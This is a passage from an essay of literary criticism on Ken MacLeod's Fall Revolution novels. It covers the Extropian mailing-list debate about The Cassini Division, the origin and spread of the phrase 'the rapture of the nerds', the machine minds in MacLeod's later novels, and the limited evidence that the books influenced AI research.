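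Speculiction reaches a similar view without the theory, arguing that the novels are political experiments rather than statements, and that readers learn most by comparing *The Sky Road* with the other books. This comparison is something like an experiment with two groups, since both futures start from the same world and only one leads to the fast folk. Because MacLeod chose the results as well as the conditions, the novels can show what a society might lose under each policy, but not how likely the policy is to succeed.

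The ending of *The Cassini Division*, in which neither side wins for good, also suits Wegner's reading. Weareastrangemonkey, commenting on MacLeod's reply, points out that Ellen May is last seen building a new socialist society in the belt near New Mars, and that by then each of the rival societies contains the beginnings of the other.

Wegner's idea fits quarrels between human societies better than the quarrel with the Jovians. In the same discussion, Matt says nothing in politics is so wonderful or so horrible that a later generation can't make it better or worse. This assumes there will be a later generation. Clovis's people have recovered enough from Myra's war to build a spaceship, but the Jovians will never have another chance to negotiate.

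## What transhumanists and later readers took from the books

Some early readers of *The Cassini Division* belonged to the Extropians mailing list, a meeting place for the movement that Sullivan and Farrell recognise in the Outwarders. In October 2000, list members argued about the novel for a month. Many of them hoped to upload themselves one day and become the kind of being exterminated in the book, whose heroine would have bombed them for doing so.

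### "People like us"

Hanson, then an assistant professor of economics, started the discussion after reading the book over a weekend. He wrote that "people like us are clearly the bad guys" and that he wanted to know what MacLeod thought their worst crimes were.

He decided that the main charge was selfishness. In his summary of the backstory, people in space had split into two factions: the "beautiful people", who had a lot of sex and wanted to help the Earth, and the nerds, who wanted to conquer the universe for their own glory. The nerds seized resources, killed many of the others and uploaded more of them as slaves. At Jupiter they merged into creatures each equal to a million minds and became self-absorbed.

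Hanson noticed that MacLeod accepted most of the Extropians' technical predictions. Uploading, wormholes and anarcho-capitalism all work in the novel, but the nerds fail because of their character. When they are powerful, they grab so much that everyone else unites to kill them, and when they are weak, they build societies that function but have no culture. He compared them to the Ferengi of *Star Trek*, greedy and sexist traders whom others find useful but would never want as friends, lovers or rulers. He admitted that people on the list tended to strike outsiders this way, and thought this helped explain why the public disliked cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.

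His defence was that "selfish techie nerds" would stay largely powerless, so their values would hardly matter. In science fiction, a few people with a new technology often decide the future, but he said this had almost never happened in reality. He argued that broad social forces cause most change, and that coalitions of many kinds of people run any organisation big enough to dominate others.

This is a strange reply to MacLeod, because it leaves open what the nerds would do if they got power. As a prediction, it has held up only in part. People with the list's interests now run some of the world's most important companies, but those companies depend on investors, customers and governments, the kind of coalition Hanson had in mind.

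### Whether one novel shows what MacLeod thinks

Broderick replied the same day that nobody could judge MacLeod's perspective from this book alone, "assuming he has just one". He pointed out that *The Sky Road* undoes part of the history and replays it. He also posted a passage from his book *Transrealist Fiction*, which describes the series as a Marxist, or perhaps post-Marxist, account of a world going through a Singularity and recovering from it. He finds the series' rival utopias troubling "even as they seduce us in succession".

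Hanson replied that he wanted to treat the novel as an expression of a common feeling about what was wrong with people like him, not to delve into MacLeod's psyche. Whether MacLeod shared the feeling matters little for that purpose, since plenty of readers evidently did.

Broderick then objected more specifically that the horrific uploads were a botched first attempt, and that MacLeod also shows kinder artificial minds, one of which narrates *The Stone Canal*. He said humans eventually accept these minds, despite some prejudice. Hanson replied that the kinder minds still lived and thought like humans, so he asked what he had got wrong.

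Hanson's pattern fits the two novels they were discussing but not the whole series. The Watchmaker minds in *The Star Fraction* were never human, yet Sullivan, who joined the discussion on October 31, considered them harmless. He added that in another of MacLeod's books, supposedly good humans turn against a friendly fast mind because they dislike the idea of living in a machine.

These examples show that MacLeod does not think every inhuman mind is evil, but readers who hope to become such a mind will find little comfort in them, because humans in his novels may reject a fast mind even when it is innocent.

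Sullivan also objected to the word "evil", which is not a concept in the Solar Union's philosophy. He described the conflict as a war between predators in which humans want to stay at the top. Despite these corrections, he called Hanson "basically right" about the Jovians' selfishness.

### The moral about upgrades

Lias also advised Hanson to be cautious because MacLeod had joked that the book's only moral was for posthumans to complete their "upgrade path" before turning aggressive. Lias doesn't say where MacLeod made the remark, so we have only Lias's word for it. The joke is poor evidence of MacLeod's opinions compared with the *Locus* interview of the same year, in which MacLeod sides with Ellen May.

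Hanson wondered what completing an upgrade path could mean. A mind that can redesign itself may never reach a final version. If it always expects to be stronger next year, following the joke's advice literally would mean putting off the war forever.

Lias's bigger complaint about the plot was that characters keep saying the posthumans have godlike intelligence, but the story can reach its ending only if they are incompetent, with too little power and no foresight. Hanson agreed. Both also felt that the book made too little of the killing. Lias got no sense of its scale, and Hanson was struck that a few infected ships led to genocide and that everyone in the story seemed to approve.

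The complaint about incompetence relates to an old difficulty in writing about superhuman minds. Sullivan says the editor John W. Campbell rejected Vinge's plan for a story about a human with greatly increased intelligence: "You can't tell this story, and neither can anyone else." According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity*, writers usually get round this by showing such minds from outside, through animals or through people who have stayed more or less human. MacLeod does this for most of *The Cassini Division*, where the Jovians are a distant threat that Ellen May cannot understand. At the climax the Jovians have to act, and they can do only what a human novelist can think of. Their defeat is therefore weak evidence that humans could beat a cleverer enemy.

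### "The Rapture for nerds"

The best-known words in the series are a joke Ellen May makes to mock the Outwarders, as Jef Poskanzer recalled in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online conversation between the two science fiction novelists and their readers.

Many evangelical Christians believe that at the Rapture, Christ will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else to face the disasters at the end of the world. Ellen May's version describes the Outwarders as a sect and uploading as their ascension. It implies that they believed in the Singularity because they wanted to be saved, and that they cared little about those they left behind. Another participant in the 2012 conversation quoted a similar suspicion from Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, who had noticed that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die.

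The phrase caught on quickly among people who liked the book. Shalizi used it in the title of his review in September 1999. Later users usually changed it to "the rapture *of* the nerds".

Accounts of who coined the phrase conflict. Pawel Frelik, reviewing two books about the Singularity for the Los Angeles Review of Books, says MacLeod used it first. Charles Stross also credited him in an interview that Canavan (2008) quoted. By 2012, however, Stross was reporting that MacLeod said he had picked it up elsewhere, though Stross couldn't remember the original source. MacLeod has denied coining the phrase. *The Cassini Division* probably popularized a joke that somebody else had made.

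Stross did much to spread the phrase. He and Cory Doctorow used it as the title of a comic novel in 2012, and Doctorow admits in Craphound's *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004) that they "nicked" it from MacLeod. Their hero, Huw Jones, is a Welsh potter who hates technology and whose parents have uploaded themselves. He ends up testifying before a galactic tribunal that is considering whether to eliminate everyone who still has a body. This reverses the situation at Jupiter, where humans debate whether to eliminate the uploads. Frelik found the book very funny but thought it had little else to offer.

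Neither Doctorow nor Stross despised the idea as much as their title suggests. In the 2012 conversation, Doctorow described the novel's attitude as "measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt". Stross said he would find it "kind of cool" if everyone uploaded tomorrow, and called himself a sceptic and not a hater. He objected to what other writers had done with Vinge's idea, complaining in the interview Canavan quoted that the Singularity had become "magic pixie dust that could do anything".

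Still, "the rapture of the nerds" was easy to use in place of an argument. In *The 21st century*, a list of questions and answers about the future, Stross simply tells readers to forget the Singularity and calls it by that name. A Space Review report on one of his talks gives the phrase as another name for the Singularity. The novelist William Gibson preferred "Geek Rapture". Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* complains about his term and suggests that novelists may feel threatened by a future more wonderful than their fiction.

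The blog post *We need a new word for the historical singularity* (2023) argues that "technological singularity" was a useful term with a clear meaning until it became the Rapture of the Nerds, and that people now need a replacement. Not everyone has given up the term. According to Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that a future in which AI surpasses humanity is already here.

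People who dismiss the Singularity as "the Rapture for nerds" tend to forget Sullivan's point that in the novel the nerds were right. Their heaven is real, though a poor one, because the first fast folk break down.

Sullivan also showed that the joke applies to only one of several ideas that people call the Singularity. He named this one the "Technorapture", in which technology advances explosively within hours and everyone on Earth uploads and perhaps vanishes. The joke fits Vinge's original argument much less well, which was that people who learn to increase intelligence will produce minds that can increase it further, and that nobody can predict what such minds will do. This could happen without anything like the Rapture, and comparing it to a religion doesn't show whether it will.

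### MacLeod's later machines

MacLeod turned the joke into a plot in *Newton's Wake* (2004). An American military AI that directs weapons becomes conscious at the start of a war with Europe. In the "Hard Rapture" that follows, computer systems grow explosively and kill or absorb most of humanity. The machines and the people they absorbed then become posthuman and leave, and nobody knows where they went.

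These minds have already left, so the survivors salvage what remains and don't have to decide whether to destroy them, as the Solar Union does. The heroine, Lucinda Carlyle, is a "combat archaeologist" from a family of Scottish gangsters who control a network of wormholes. She leads a team to a distant planet to salvage posthuman technology. On Earth, partly sentient war machines remain in varying states of dormancy. Carlyle has only the property the posthumans abandoned, some of which fights back, and she can't question the posthumans themselves, as people could question the Jovians.

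MacLeod returned to the ownership of conscious machines in the Corporation Wars trilogy (2016–2017). *Russell Letson Reviews The Corporation Wars* links the trilogy to the Fall Revolution through its uploaded minds, its argument over whether AIs are persons and its clashing ideologies. A thousand years from now, robots are preparing a planetary system 24 light-years away for human settlers. AI supervisors, which carry out the policies of a government back home, forbid the robots to become self-aware. When some do, the supervisors wake the recorded minds of long-dead war criminals, train them in simulations and send them into battle in machine bodies. As at Jupiter, those in charge use copied minds for work that nobody would volunteer to do.

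The rebel robots, or freebots, have the same legal problem as Dee Model but lack a human face to win them sympathy. They are legally property, but corporations are legally persons, so each robot registers a company to own its body and everything it thinks or makes. The robots can afford to buy themselves as scrap, through shell companies, because conscious machines are listed in the accounts as "malfunctioning and of low value". One of them admits that this is sad and that they would rather be persons in their own right.

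A court can accept this arrangement without deciding whether a robot has a mind, but it protects only those who find out about it and can pay. The arrangement resembles Salib and Goldstein's later proposal for machine property rights, but this doesn't show that they took the idea from MacLeod, since lawyers already know that companies are legal persons.

The trilogy also allows an alliance of a kind the Jovians never get. The freebots share an awareness they call the consensus, which is the basis for a society without leaders. Humans cannot join it, even if they want to, but on one moon a group of rebel uploads allies with the freebots anyway. Mary-Lou Smith thought minds should work together if they could, and these minds can do so without understanding each other from the inside.

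Artificial minds matter less in the Lightspeed trilogy (2021–2024). Each of its three great powers has an AI. The Union, which MacLeod describes as a self-righteous socialist society, has a friendly one named Iskander, an arrangement that would have horrified the Solar Union of the Fall Revolution novels. In a *Locus* interview quoted in Adelaide Fan Review (2024), MacLeod says these AIs mostly follow along in the background, and he doubts that the books take "the serious conversation of artificial intelligence very far forward".

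### What he says about real AI

Sullivan told the Extropians that MacLeod did not believe in AI at all, though he couldn't explain why. He recalled MacLeod saying that libertarians tended to favour the idea, while socialists avoided it even though they were otherwise materialists. Iain M. Banks was the obvious exception. Five years later, Sullivan suggested that a Marxist upbringing might make Scottish writers more willing to treat bodies and brains as machines that people could rebuild. Both remarks could describe MacLeod, who has written about thinking machines for thirty years but is not convinced that anyone can build one.

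MacLeod gave his fullest recent account in an interview for Huawei, shortly before he was a guest of honour at the 2024 World Science Fiction Convention. He said the science fiction writers of the 1990s "really bought into the hype" about AI and nanotechnology and oversold what would soon be possible, a criticism that applies to his own early novels. But he said he had not expected ChatGPT, and that real progress had been "slow but spectacular".

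He thought AI could write believable lies but not yet believable fiction, and he called the lies a danger nobody had foreseen. He hoped it would take over dull work like his old job as a dispatch clerk, where he typed the same invoices again and again. He was struck that the big developers kept building AI while warning that it threatened the human race. He wanted regulation, but feared that if open societies slowed the work, it might move to "less responsible actors", a problem the Solar Union also faces with New Mars.

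A company that sells AI published these remarks, which may have affected the questions, though MacLeod's answers were unflattering to the industry. The remarks are also more than two years old. In February 2026 he appeared on a podcast whose page, *Ken MacLeod: Imagined Futures*, mentions his scepticism about today's "power-hungry 'AI'", presumably meaning its use of electricity.

### How much influence there is evidence for

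The clearest influence is on language and on other novelists. Besides the title he and Stross borrowed, Doctorow took the name Webblies, for a union of online workers, from MacLeod and thanked him for it in *For the Win* (2010).

The books have also kept the respect of critics. The Science Fiction Foundation published a collection of essays on MacLeod in 2003, and Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, counts *The Cassini Division* among the 75 best science fiction novels of 1984 to 2003. The essays that have done most to explain the series, by Farrell, Shalizi and Walton on egoism, power and history, were written for a 2015 seminar on the group blog Crooked Timber. Another contributor, Harihareswara (2015), wrote that she had been afraid to read MacLeod in case she didn't know enough about the history of communism, although she had studied Russian and political science at Berkeley.

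There is no good evidence that the novels shaped research on AI safety. They could easily have done so through the Extropians list, because Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did much to establish the field, both belonged to it around that time. But neither wrote any of the messages described above. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is a long study of a society of uploads, most of which run about a thousand times faster than humans, but he had already published an essay on the economics of uploads in 1994, four years before MacLeod's novel.

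The argument about declining and rising powers also has a separate origin. Political scientists who apply it to AI take it from a paper Fearon published three years before *The Cassini Division*.

Farrell and Shalizi are the most tempting case for the books' influence, since both know MacLeod's work well and now write about AI. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that predictions about all-powerful machines rest on myths at least twenty years older than today's language models. They expect futures much "messier and more varied", as imperfect technologies collide with imperfect societies. That could also describe the Fall Revolution, but a political scientist and a statistician might well have reached the same conclusion without reading any science fiction.

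The evidence of influence is stronger for MacLeod's friend Banks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has praised Banks's Culture novels as the best picture of life after human-level AI, and Elon Musk named SpaceX's landing platforms after spaceships in Banks's books. Banks may appeal more to people who build AI because his novels show machines that succeed and humans who are glad of it. In MacLeod's best-known novel, such people would end up in Jupiter, facing bombardment by comets.
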